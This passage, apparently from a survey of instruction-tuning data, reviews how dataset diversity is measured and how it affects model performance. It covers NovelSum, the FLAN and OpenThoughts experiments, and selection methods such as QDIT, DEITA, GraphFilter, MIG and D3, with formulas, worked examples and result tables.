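A lower value means the dataset is closer to the reference and therefore more diverse. If the two reference examples have no similarity, a pair with similarity 0.5 has a distance of 0.14, and a pair with similarity 0.9 has a distance of 0.83. This measure doesn't rate fifty copies at each end of a line as diverse, but it is too sensitive to duplicates. A single pair of exact duplicates makes the determinant zero and the distance infinite, even if the other examples are all different.

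Wang, Shen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between this distance and AlpacaEval win rates across nine instruction datasets. Lower distances mean more diversity, so more diverse datasets tended to have higher win rates. They got a useful prediction only when they represented each example by its gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. Ordinary text embeddings didn't work. A gradient depends on the response as well as the prompt, and measured diversity rose when a more capable model had written the responses. The correlation may therefore partly reflect better or longer responses.

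A selection experiment by Wang, Shen and colleagues gives some idea of how much diversity helps by itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 of 50,000 Alpaca examples. The model won 18% of AlpacaEval comparisons when the examples were chosen at random, 26% when they were chosen to maximise gradient diversity, and 39% when they were the ones with the longest responses. The diverse selection made almost no difference to the average benchmark score (21.7 against 21.6). On UltraChat, which was already more diverse, maximising diversity raised the win rate only from 57% to 58%. They conclude that random selection may be good enough for a dataset that is already diverse, once duplicates are removed.

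The gradients also had to be scaled to the same length. Without this step, selecting for diversity on Alpaca lowered the win rate to 8%, and the model's average answer shrank to 34 tokens, compared with 90 after random selection. The researchers had already seen that methods based on diverse gradients tend to pick examples with short responses.

### NovelSum

Yang and colleagues designed their own measure, NovelSum, to deal with repetition. It adds up distances between examples, but gives more weight to close neighbours and to crowded regions:

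$$\text{NovelSum}(X) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{1}{r_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha}\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\,d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance and $r_i(j)$ is the rank of example $j$ among the neighbours of example $i$. The nearest neighbour has full weight, the second has half as much and the hundredth has very little. The density $\sigma(x_j)$ is higher when the ten nearest neighbours of $x_j$ in the whole pool are close to it. Yang and colleagues included density because mathematics and coding problems can have similar embeddings but require different solutions, so a small distance in a dense region should count for more. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5.

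In the example on the line, weighting by rank makes the gap much smaller, but the repetitive dataset still scores higher. Without the density factor, each point contributes an average of about 0.70 in the dataset with fifty copies at each end and 0.64 in the evenly spaced one. NovelSum works better on real embeddings, where the dataset of 100 repeated examples scored 0.461, well below the random sample's 0.675.

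The next table shows how closely several measures correlated with the performance of the trained models. Each figure averages two kinds of correlation, across the 53 datasets for Llama 3 8B and 25 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Yang and colleagues calculated log-determinant distance from text embeddings, not gradients, and reversed its sign so that higher means more diverse. They didn't test tag coverage.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
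|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Log-determinant distance | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

There are two reasons to discount the high correlation of 0.97. First, of the 20 kinds of dataset in the Llama experiments, eight consist of repeated examples, including one example repeated 10,000 times. Any measure that detects heavy repetition will get a high correlation on such a collection, even if it can't rank the ordinary datasets. Second, the correlation depends on the settings, falling to 0.81 with $\alpha$ at 2 and to 0.76 with $\beta$ at 1.

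Yang and colleagues also assume that performance reflects a dataset's true diversity, because they kept the size fixed and used no quality filters. But some of their datasets came entirely from Dolly or Alpaca, whose responses are shorter and often worse than ShareGPT's. Dolly had a lower NovelSum than ShareGPT (0.50 against 0.628) and produced a worse model, but response quality alone could explain the worse model.

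A better test is whether choosing data by NovelSum improves a model. Yang and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from the pool by repeatedly adding the most novel one. Llama 3 8B trained on these examples scored 6.47 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.18 when trained on a random selection, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 78.1%, compared with 75.5%. The gains are real but modest, and conversation form probably played little part in them, because the embeddings covered only the first 256 tokens of each example and missed the later turns of long conversations.

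### A threshold in a toy task

Changing a real dataset's diversity usually changes its quality too. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this by using a task where each prompt has only one correct answer. The prompt gives a rule and a string of letters, and the model must replace the first match. For the rule "an → ot" and the string "banana", the answer is "botana". Each rule counts as a separate instruction. The researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch, varying the number of distinct rules but always using one million examples. They tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules that hadn't appeared in training.

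Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though they saw more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always learned to, even when there were so many rules that each had only a handful of examples. The change came abruptly, at around 400 rules. A plausible explanation is that a model can memorise what to do for a few hundred rules, but with more than that it is easier to learn the general procedure.

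Training on many rules wasn't enough if they were all of one type. In a further experiment, the text to be replaced had to consist of repeated letters (such as "aaabbbccc"), a repeated sequence ("abcabc") or a sequence and its mirror image. Models trained on one of these patterns scored zero on rules with looser patterns or none. Models trained on all three could generalise if they had seen more than 500 rules. Variety in the strings also helped. When the text to be replaced could appear up to 20 times in a test string, a model trained on 500 rules reached 62% accuracy if its training strings had varied in the same way. Accuracy was at most 7% if the text appeared the same number of times in every training string.

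Uneven data could undo the benefit of diversity. Zhang and colleagues made some rules very common in the training data and others very rare. This barely affected models trained on 10,000 rules or more, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the distribution became too uneven. Many of the rules were then so rare that the model was in effect training on fewer than 500. The same could happen to a public dataset with 1,800 tasks if a few large tasks supply most of the examples.

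The threshold itself probably won't carry over to chat models. These small models began with no knowledge of language and had to learn a single operation on 26 letters. Pretraining already covers most of what people ask chat models to do, and instruction tuning may only need to elicit those abilities. The distinct instructions in a dataset of real requests, such as ShareGPT, also can't be counted the way rules can.

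Zhang and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, on a harder version of the task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. Training on more distinct instructions again helped the model follow new ones. With few instructions, it succeeded only where the rule didn't apply and it could copy the sentence unchanged. This supports the general claim about pretrained models, but the task is still artificial.

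The same researchers then used real datasets in *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024). They started with 20,000 coding examples and replaced some with general requests from Alpaca. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a model pretrained on code, averaged 64.2 on coding tests after training on the coding examples alone. Replacing 2,000 of them raised the average to 67.1, higher than the 66.4 from training on 75,000 coding examples, but replacing 5,000 lowered it to 64.5. A second coding model, CodeQwen 7B, also scored highest among the Alpaca mixtures when a tenth of the data was general. Differences of two or three points on small benchmarks can partly be chance, but the agreement between the models makes that less likely.

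The results for general-purpose models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems in mathematics, code and logic. With the total held at 80,000 examples, replacing 20,000 UltraInteract examples with Open Orca data raised the overall score from 41.7 to 45.9. Nearly all of the gain came from a test of following precise instructions, such as length limits. Without that test, the score was slightly lower with Open Orca (51.2) than without it (51.6). The broader data improved instruction following but not reasoning. Adding Open Orca also changed the source of the responses, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of diverse prompts.

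### More tasks in FLAN

The FLAN experiments provide evidence on a much larger scale. Wei and colleagues found that their model did better on unseen tasks as they trained it on more clusters of tasks. Longpre and colleagues then trained models of five sizes on random subsets of Flan 2022, from eight tasks up to the full collection of more than 1,800. They tested the models on eight tasks that were in every training set and on MMLU, which was held out of training.

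On the familiar tasks, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, although larger models peaked later and lost less. On MMLU, scores kept rising up to the full collection for every model size except the smallest. The MMLU scores grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, so going from eight tasks to 16 helped about as much as going from 900 to 1,800. Each extra task added less than the last, but adding more continued to help up to the full collection. Whether FLAN's gains flattened after a few hundred tasks, as is sometimes said, therefore depends on whether one counts the gain per task or per doubling.

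Developers can make new tasks from existing data. When Longpre and colleagues removed the tasks that FLAN's developers had made by reversing existing ones, the 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score dropped from 50.3 to 41.7, while its score on familiar tasks stayed at 73.8. Testing only on familiar tasks would have missed the benefit of the extra variety.

Even so, FLAN V2 came last for chat in the Camels comparison. Adding more research tasks doesn't vary the form of the conversation or the kind of response. If those were the kinds of diversity Meta's team found missing, more research tasks would not have supplied them.

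### Topics, tags and tokens

In most real comparisons, the more diverse dataset also has different authors. To remove this difference, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, collected 117,000 prompts from Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and LIMA, discarded all the original responses, and had a single model answer every prompt. The model was Nemotron, Nvidia's tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Response quality was then about the same throughout.

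The researchers varied diversity at three levels. For topics, they grouped embeddings into about 2,000 clusters and drew examples from more or fewer of them. For tags, they used a method like InsTag's, with about 5,000 groups of tags. For tokens, they varied how many distinct mid-frequency tokens a dataset contained, counting those that appeared between 10 and 500 times in the pool. More common tokens tend to be words like "the", and rarer ones are often names or typos. The researchers varied prompts and responses separately, at three dataset sizes, and tuned Llama 2 7B on each dataset.

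A model judge compared each tuned model with one trained on 10,000 randomly chosen examples, using prompts from AlpacaEval and from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. A score of 50 means the two models were equal. For each type of diversity, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores. The table shows each line's slope multiplied by 100, which is the number of points gained from the lowest to the highest diversity they could achieve.

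| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in prompts | 2.37 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Tags in prompts | 4.93 | 3.75 | 2.07 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.45 | −2.83 | −1.80 |
| Topics in responses | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Tags in responses | 3.61 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| Tokens in responses | 5.35 | 6.68 | 10.06 |

Diverse topics and tags helped in both prompts and responses, and tags helped more. The benefit of varied prompts shrank as the datasets grew, perhaps because any 30,000 prompts chosen from 117,000 will be fairly varied. Diverse tokens helped in responses, where the loss applies to them directly, but did harm in prompts. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that prompts need to repeat familiar phrases often enough for a model to learn how to act on them. They didn't test this explanation, and the harm may instead arise because choosing prompts for their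 unusual tokens selects odd prompts.

The slopes aren't directly comparable, because the full range from lowest to highest means something different for each type of diversity. But the difference in sign between tokens in prompts and tokens in responses appeared at all three sizes, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Long responses also contain more distinct tokens, which could have explained the result for responses. Across the datasets of 10,000, average response length had a correlation of 0.73 with performance. The correlation for entropy, which measures how evenly a dataset uses its vocabulary, was 0.58. If token $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all tokens, the entropy is

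$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Four equally common tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one of them makes up 97% of the text and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. To separate the effect of vocabulary from that of length, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with responses of about 500 tokens, and scores still rose with token diversity.

The relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers counted words instead of the model's own tokens. If a rich vocabulary explained the effect, counting words should have worked nearly as well. The researchers think the units have to match those the model trains on. They may be right, but the reason for the effect is still unclear. Nemotron was also the judge, although it had written the training responses. But scores from GPT-4o and another judge showed the same trend on some of the datasets, and Llama 3 8B's MMLU scores also rose with token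 diversity.

This needn't conflict with SCAR's results on consistent style. One model wrote all the responses here, so the varied tokens probably came from varied content.

### When a few good sources beat many

The strongest evidence against breadth comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project to build open training data for such models, tested 27 sources of coding questions. It took 31,600 questions from each source, used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to answer them, and tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on each resulting dataset. The best source produced an average score of 38.8 on tests of code, mathematics and science, and the worst produced 21.6.

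They then mixed the top-ranked sources in equal parts, keeping the total at 31,600. The average score was 39.9 with one source, 41.3 with two, 38.6 with four, 37.0 with eight and 36.4 with sixteen. No mixture of more than two sources did better in mathematics or science either. Guha and colleagues concluded that question quality mattered more than the diversity gained by mixing sources.

However, the experiment lowers quality as it raises diversity. Each added source had done worse by itself than the ones before it, and because the total was fixed, its questions replaced better ones. The result therefore shows what to expect from adding the next-best source, but not whether diversity helps when the sources are equally good. A mixture of the top two sources, which scored 38.8 and 38.4 separately, scored higher than either, which suggests that diversity can help in that case.

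Another of their experiments tested the diversity of questions more directly by varying the number of questions without changing the source. It compared datasets with one answer per question to datasets with far fewer questions and up to 16 different answers to each. For science, with exact duplicates removed, the average score was 36.2 with 16 answers per question and 35.0 with one, so cutting the number of distinct questions to about 2,000 did no harm. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) similarly reports that, with only 50 examples, it made little difference whether they covered 50 problems or gave five solutions to each of ten.

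Two more studies found no benefit from mixing sources. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), math and coding models did best when trained on only the top one or two sources. This study took its ranking of sources from OpenThoughts, so it isn't fully independent. In *HoneyBee* (2025), which concerns reasoning about images, a mixture did no better than the best single source.

What the models had to learn may explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. Qwen 2.5 7B already knew a lot of mathematics and had been through instruction tuning. It mainly needed to learn to reason at length before answering, and a few thousand good demonstrations may teach that about equally well whichever set of problems they use. The tests were also similar to the training data, so a model could lose the ability to write a tactful email without its score changing. By contrast, LIMA, which trained a chat model,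 found that varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" prompts.

The final OpenThoughts dataset takes its questions from only five sources, one for mathematics and two each for code and science, but it still covers all three subjects, with 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The researchers reduced the number of sources within each subject, where a weak source could only displace a stronger one, but kept every subject on which they intended to test the model.

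## Choosing between quality and diversity when the budget is fixed

A training set of fixed size, like each of the OpenThoughts mixtures, can add new examples only by removing others. The 10,000 highest-scored examples in a pool have the highest average score of any 10,000 in it, so replacing some of them with examples on other topics lowers that average or leaves it unchanged.

The best-scored examples usually cluster in some topics, so selecting them reduces coverage of the others. *CoachLM* (2023) warns that filtering can leave a dataset with almost nothing from some categories, and cites AlpaGasus's loss of coding examples. *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) likewise warns that taking the top scores often produces redundant examples in some domains and too few in others.

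Suppose a pool has four examples and the budget allows two. Three of the four are requests for a sorting function in nearly the same words, with scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8. The fourth is a request for help with a letter to a landlord and has a score of 4.0. Choosing by score alone selects the top two sorting examples, which average 4.95, and leaves the letter out of the training set. Choosing the top sorting example and the letter covers both topics but lowers the average to 4.5. Scoring each example separately isn't enough to determine which pair is better, because the value of the second sorting example depends on whether the first is already in the set.

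### QDIT

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, put both considerations into one formula. Their method, Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning (QDIT), measures how well a chosen set $A$ covers the whole pool $V$:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a, v)$$

Coverage is the sum of each pool example's similarity to the closest chosen example, where similarity is the cosine between prompt embeddings. In the small pool above, suppose the sorting prompts have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the letter. Choosing only the 5.0 example gives a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.9. Adding the 4.9 example raises this to 3.0, while adding the letter instead raises it to 3.8.

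QDIT builds its set one example at a time. At each step it takes the candidate $a$ with the highest value of

$$f(a \mid A) = (1-\alpha)\,\big[d(A \cup \{a\}) - d(A)\big] + \alpha\, q(a)$$

where $q(a)$ is the quality score and $\alpha$ sets the balance. At $\alpha = 1$ only quality counts, and at $\alpha = 0$ only coverage. The 5.0 example comes first at any $\alpha$ above 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the second step compares 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 4.9 = 2.02 for the 4.9 example with 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 2.14 for the letter, so QDIT takes the letter. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, the values are 3.46 and 3.07, and it takes the second sorting example.

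The right $\alpha$ therefore depends on the scales of the two terms. Coverage is a sum over the whole pool, so in a pool of thousands an early choice can add far more than 0.9 to it. Bukharin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7 for four datasets and 0.9 for the fifth.

They tuned LLaMA 7B on 3,000 examples from Alpaca, 1,000 from Dolly, and 10,000 each from UltraChat, LMSYS-Chat (a million logged conversations) and a mixture of 270,000 public examples. ChatGPT graded the quality of the Alpaca examples, and a reward model scored the rest. Claude 2 then compared each model with one trained on all of Alpaca. In the table, a winning score of 1 means the two models did equally well. The hardest tenth is the 10% of test prompts on which a model's responses got the lowest reward scores.

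| Dataset | All prompts: random | Quality only | QDIT | Hardest tenth: random | Quality only | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.138 | 1.224 | 1.226 | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 1.113 | 1.198 | 1.224 | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Mixture | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Alpaca | 0.929 | 0.920 | 1.026 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
| Dolly | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.739 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

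Bukharin and colleagues found that lowering $\alpha$ raised coverage but reduced average quality. Starting from quality alone, they could at first gain a good deal of coverage with only a small loss in quality. Models usually did best with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.9, and clearly worse at 0.1 and at 1.

They also conclude that diversity helps most where a model is weakest. Averaged over the five datasets, QDIT's winning score was about 0.04 higher than that of quality-only selection on all prompts and 0.06 higher on the hardest tenth. For LMSYS-Chat and Alpaca, selecting for quality alone did worse than random selection on the hardest tenth.

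The pattern in the averages does not hold on every dataset. On Alpaca, QDIT gained more over all prompts than on the hardest ones, and on the mixture it lost a little on the hardest. Bukharin and colleagues also report that QDIT raised the mean reward score by 1.5% and the score for the lowest tenth by 5.2%. Those percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the lowest tenth starts from a much smaller number and a reward score has no natural zero. On the mixture, the lowest tenth rose more than the mean in percentage terms but less in points (0.08 against 0.14). Still, the lowest tenth improved on all five datasets, while the top tenth showed no consistent change.

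A plausible reason for the difference is that a model tends to do worst on requests unlike anything in its training set, so examples of a missing topic improve those responses and hardly affect the rest. Suppose responses score 7 on nine-tenths of prompts and 2 on the remaining tenth, which are about an uncovered topic. Covering that topic might raise its score to 3, which would raise the average for the worst tenth by one point but the overall average by only 0.1.

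In an example from Bukharin and colleagues, a test prompt was a request for help with a short video. The closest prompt in the quality-only set had nothing to do with videos, and the model trained on that set only repeated the user's requirements. QDIT's set included a request about making a short video on nutrition, and the model trained on it gave useful suggestions. QDIT's sets also contained the closest match to a test prompt more often than the quality-only sets did, though the researchers caution that it is hard to attribute the improvement directly to this.

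### DEITA and near-duplicates

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presents DEITA, a method with a simpler rule for diversity. DEITA multiplies each example's complexity score by its quality score, ranks the pool by the product and works down from the top. It skips any example whose embedding is too similar to one already taken, and stops when the budget is full. In the four-example pool, it would take the sorting example that scored 5.0, skip the other two sorting examples as near-duplicates and take the letter.

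LLaMA 13B scored 6.46 on MT-Bench with 6,000 examples selected from a pool of 300,000 (ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM), compared with 5.84 with 6,000 random examples. Mistral 7B scored 7.32 with 10,000 selected examples, compared with 5.89 with random selection. Selecting by the quality score alone helped more in a weaker pool of Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN examples, where it raised MT-Bench from 4.93 to 5.67, about twice the gain from the same method in the stronger pool.

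The rule removes near-copies but doesn't otherwise promote diversity, so fifty different questions about Python would all pass if they scored well. Bukharin and colleagues tried a version of this rule with their own quality scores, and a second method that took equal numbers of examples from 100 clusters. Both did slightly worse than QDIT on average and often much worse on the hardest prompts. Equal quotas have a different weakness, because the method has to take examples even from clusters that contain only poor ones.

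DEITA also favours long examples. It adds up the scores of all the turns in a conversation, and Mirza and colleagues found that its complexity score was strongly biased towards long texts. They tested DEITA on a deliberately skewed pool of 366,000 examples, nearly all from two of their seven task types, and its selection was even more skewed than the pool. Their own method, which sets a quota for each type, restored the balance, but the resulting model was no better, and no method clearly beat random selection. They tested only one kind of skew, so this doesn't show that balance is useless.

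Liu and colleagues found that training on 3,000 of DEITA's examples worked about as well as training on all 300,000, but MT-Bench scores eventually fell as the budget grew and they selected more examples. They concluded that even a strong pool has a limited supply of good examples.

### New phrases in a graph

Wu, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, measure diversity by wording. Their method, GraphFilter, builds a bipartite graph, meaning one with two kinds of node and links only between the kinds. One kind is the prompts. The other is every word and every two- or three-word phrase that the prompts contain. The priority of a prompt $u$ is

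$$\phi(u) = \text{IFD}(u) \times \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_u} \text{TF}(v)\,\log\frac{N}{d_v}$$

where $\mathcal{V}_u$ is the set of phrases still linked to the prompt, $\text{TF}(v)$ is how often a phrase appears in it, and $d_v$ is how many of the $N$ prompts contain that phrase. IFD, in its perplexity version, stands in for quality. In a pool of 10,000 prompts, a phrase that appears once in the prompt and in 1,000 prompts overall adds 2.3, and one found in only ten prompts adds 6.9. After taking the prompt with the highest priority, GraphFilter deletes its phrases from the graph, which lowers the priority of every other prompt that shares them.

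Wu and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from Magpie, a set of 300,000 that Llama 3 70B had generated. Llama 3 8B trained on this selection averaged 47.97 over six tests, compared with 45.51 for random selection and 47.19 for InsTag's tag coverage, the next-best method. The average rose from 36.55 to 39.38 with Mistral 7B and from 33.03 to 35.06 with Gemma 2 2B. Both parts of the formula contributed, since Llama 3 8B's average fell to 46.58 without the quality score and to 46.78 without the phrase weights.

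Like Self-Instruct's filter, GraphFilter can't detect paraphrases. It also favours long prompts because it sums over phrases, although choosing the longest prompts did worse than random selection with all three models. Since one strong model generated all of Magpie, this experiment doesn't show how well GraphFilter would work on a pool with many bad responses.

One result conflicts with the token-diversity tests by Li, Li and colleagues, who found that varied tokens helped in responses and did harm in prompts. When Wu and colleagues applied GraphFilter to responses instead of prompts, the average fell to 44.68, below random selection. The conflict may arise partly because GraphFilter counts phrases as well as single words. Counting only single words still improved the average, but by less (46.48).

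### Diminishing returns on a label graph

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MIG*, replace phrases with InsTag-style labels for what a prompt asks. Their method, whose name stands for maximising information gain, connects labels with similar meanings. Each example adds its DEITA score to all of its labels, and some of that score spreads to neighbouring labels. The information in a dataset $D$ is

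$$E(D) = \sum_{k} \Big(\sum_{i \in D} s_i\,(A v_i)_k\Big)^{0.8}$$

where $s_i$ is the example's score, $v_i$ marks its labels, $A$ does the spreading and $k$ runs over all labels. The exponent makes each further contribution to a label worth less. In the four-example pool, suppose each topic has one label and nothing spreads. The 5.0 example gives its label a value of $5^{0.8} = 3.62$. Adding the 4.9 example raises this to $9.9^{0.8} = 6.26$, a gain of 2.64. The letter starts a new label and gains $4^{0.8} = 3.03$, so MIG takes the letter despite its lower score.

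Chen and colleagues compared several selection methods on the same data pools. They selected 50,000 examples from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 (939,000 examples) and from OpenHermes 2.5, and 6,000 from DEITA's pool of 300,000. Each score averages results from six benchmarks and three tests judged by a model, with the two groups weighted equally.

| Pool and base model | Random | DEITA | QDIT | MIG | Whole pool |
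|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.81 | 52.83 | 53.12 | 55.32 | 53.59 |
| Tulu 3, Mistral 7B | 48.51 | 47.69 | 48.84 | 51.73 | not reported |
| Tulu 3, Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.32 | 58.11 | 58.50 | 59.81 | 57.74 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.34 | 47.08 | 47.80 | 48.21 | 49.20 |
| DEITA's pool, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.81 | 40.15 | 40.81 | 41.80 | 42.19 |

MIG beat the other selection methods every time, by 0.4 to 2.9 points in these columns. DEITA's gains over random selection were much smaller than in its own paper, and with Mistral it did worse than random selection, scoring 11.6 on a coding test where random selection scored 42.1. Chen and colleagues suspect that scores like DEITA's favour long conversations with many turns, whereas mathematics and coding examples usually have one.

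MIG's advantage depends partly on careful tuning. Chen and colleagues searched for the best number of labels, similarity threshold and amount of spreading, and they list the need for this search as a limitation. Without spreading, the Llama average on Tulu 3 fell from 55.32 to 52.56, below QDIT's. MIG's selection outperformed all of Tulu 3 because of its results on the judged tests. On GSM, Llama scored 72.0 after training on MIG's selection, compared with 83.4 after training on the full pool.

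QDIT and MIG both assume that an example cannot become more useful as the set grows. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) objects that some examples are more useful together than separately. Its method sets how much data to take from each domain, and it outperformed both DEITA and selection with QDIT's coverage function.

### Difficulty and dependability

*D3* (2025) multiplies three quantities and takes the example with the highest product at each step:

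- diversity, the distance from the example to the nearest one already chosen
- difficulty, how badly the model predicts the response
- dependability, the probability a teacher model gives to rating the example as good

Loss alone is a flawed measure of difficulty, because a token can have a high loss either when the model is wrong or when many continuations would have been reasonable. D3's difficulty measure therefore gives a token less weight when the model spreads its probability over many options, which leaves most of the weight on confident mistakes.

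Multiplying by distance penalises repetition heavily. If the scores in the four-example pool were difficulty times dependability, the 4.9 example would get 4.9 × 0.1 = 0.49 and the letter would get 4.0 × 0.9 = 3.6. The method also needs dependability because the examples furthest from all others may simply be strange.

The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on 5% of each of three datasets and used Qwen 2.5 32B to compare each tuned model with one trained on the full dataset. The next table shows the winning scores, including those for versions with one quantity removed.

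| Selection | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| D3 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| D3 without diversity | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| D3 without difficulty | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| D3 without dependability | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

Removing diversity reduced performance the most on all three datasets and made the method worse than random selection. The drop was very large on Alpaca. Dependability mattered less on the two datasets with better responses, where the teacher rated nearly all responses favorably.

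Difficulty may not always belong in the product. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that a method balancing difficulty with diversity usually did worse than the best method based on difficulty alone. Selecting purely for coverage came close to full-data performance with 25% of the data. D3's advantage also shrinks as the budget grows, because it has to include weaker or more repetitive examples. Scoring also requires a teacher and a briefly tuned copy of the model.

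### How the size of the budget matters

Wu and colleagues found that selecting by IFD alone worked best with 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Selecting for coverage with InsTag did poorly at those sizes but beat IFD at larger ones. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) reports the same reversal for data that combines images and text. Selecting for quality alone beat selecting for coverage alone at 5% of the pool but did worse at larger budgets, and using both was best at every budget.

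This seems to contradict *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026), in which accounting for diversity helped more as the budget shrank. Bukharin and colleagues also saw QDIT's largest gains with small datasets. But both studies added diversity to a method that already screened for quality or relevance. Selecting for coverage alone lets in bad examples, and each one takes up a larger share of a small dataset. A redundant example wastes the same share, so quality and diversity both matter more when the budget is small.

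The budget may also have to cover data selection. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a selector that uses 20 of 100 units. That leaves 80 for training, compared with nearly 100 under random selection, so the better subset may produce the worse model. Selection times vary widely. On the same machine, GraphFilter took 2.5 hours to choose 10,000 examples and DEITA took 22.7. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Tulu 3, QDIT took about 190 times as long as MIG.

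### Whether the trade-off belongs to the data

Some of the apparent trade-off comes from the selection method. *H-MSAE* (2026) compared sets of 50,000 examples by their average DEITA quality score and by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary. A random set scored 3.85 for quality and 156.1 for rank. MIG's set scored much higher for quality (4.60) but lower for rank (149.1), as the trade-off predicts. DEITA's set scored lower than the random one on both measures (3.78 and 150.1), and the set chosen by H-MSAE's own method scored highest on both. A selection method can therefore reduce diversity without improving quality, and a better one can improve both.

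Even a perfect selector can only choose from what the pool contains, but the pool itself can be changed. Most of these methods measure diversity from the prompts, while the faults they are meant to filter out are often in the responses. *CoachLM* proposes revising weak examples instead of discarding them, which keeps their categories in the dataset. GPT4-Alpaca had already shown that new responses to almost the same prompts could greatly improve a model's win rate.

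*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) compares the two approaches. The researchers took texts from the web, had a model write a prompt that each text could answer, and filtered the resulting pairs. Llama 2 70B had a win rate of 87.4% after training on 51,200 of these pairs. When Llama 2 70B Chat also rewrote the responses, the win rate rose to 91.7%, and it was 90.2% with half as many rewritten examples. The rewritten responses fell between the web texts and what the chat model would have written unaided, so they probably kept some of the web's variety.

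In the four-example pool, rewriting the response about the letter might raise its score from 4.0 to 4.9. The best pair would then cover both topics with an average of 4.95, the same average as the two sorting examples, so the trade-off would disappear. Rewriting won't help if the prompt makes no sense or if the pool has no prompt about letters. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* generates new examples for gaps that no selection from the pool could fill.

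## How many examples are needed

Meta's developers stopped at 27,540 examples, but an earlier project, also largely from Meta, had used only 1,000. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples, with no preference data. They deliberately varied the prompts but kept the responses in the same helpful-assistant style.

### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou and colleagues took 750 examples from websites, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. Lengths in the table are averages in tokens.

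| Source | Examples | Prompt length | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from physics to cooking. The researchers sampled its sites fairly evenly so that programming wouldn't dominate. They took highly rated questions with their top answers, then dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They picked stories and poems by hand from Reddit, where jokes often get the most votes. They wrote their own responses in one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it, because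 preliminary experiments suggested that a consistent format helped.

LIMA's thousand examples are more training material than they sound. Their responses average about 685 tokens, roughly ten times as long as Alpaca's, so LIMA has about a fifth as many response tokens as Alpaca with only a fiftieth as many examples. More than half of LIMA's response tokens come from wikiHow. The researchers also trained for up to 15 passes over the data. Perplexity on held-out text got worse as the model's responses got better, so they chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts set aside from training.

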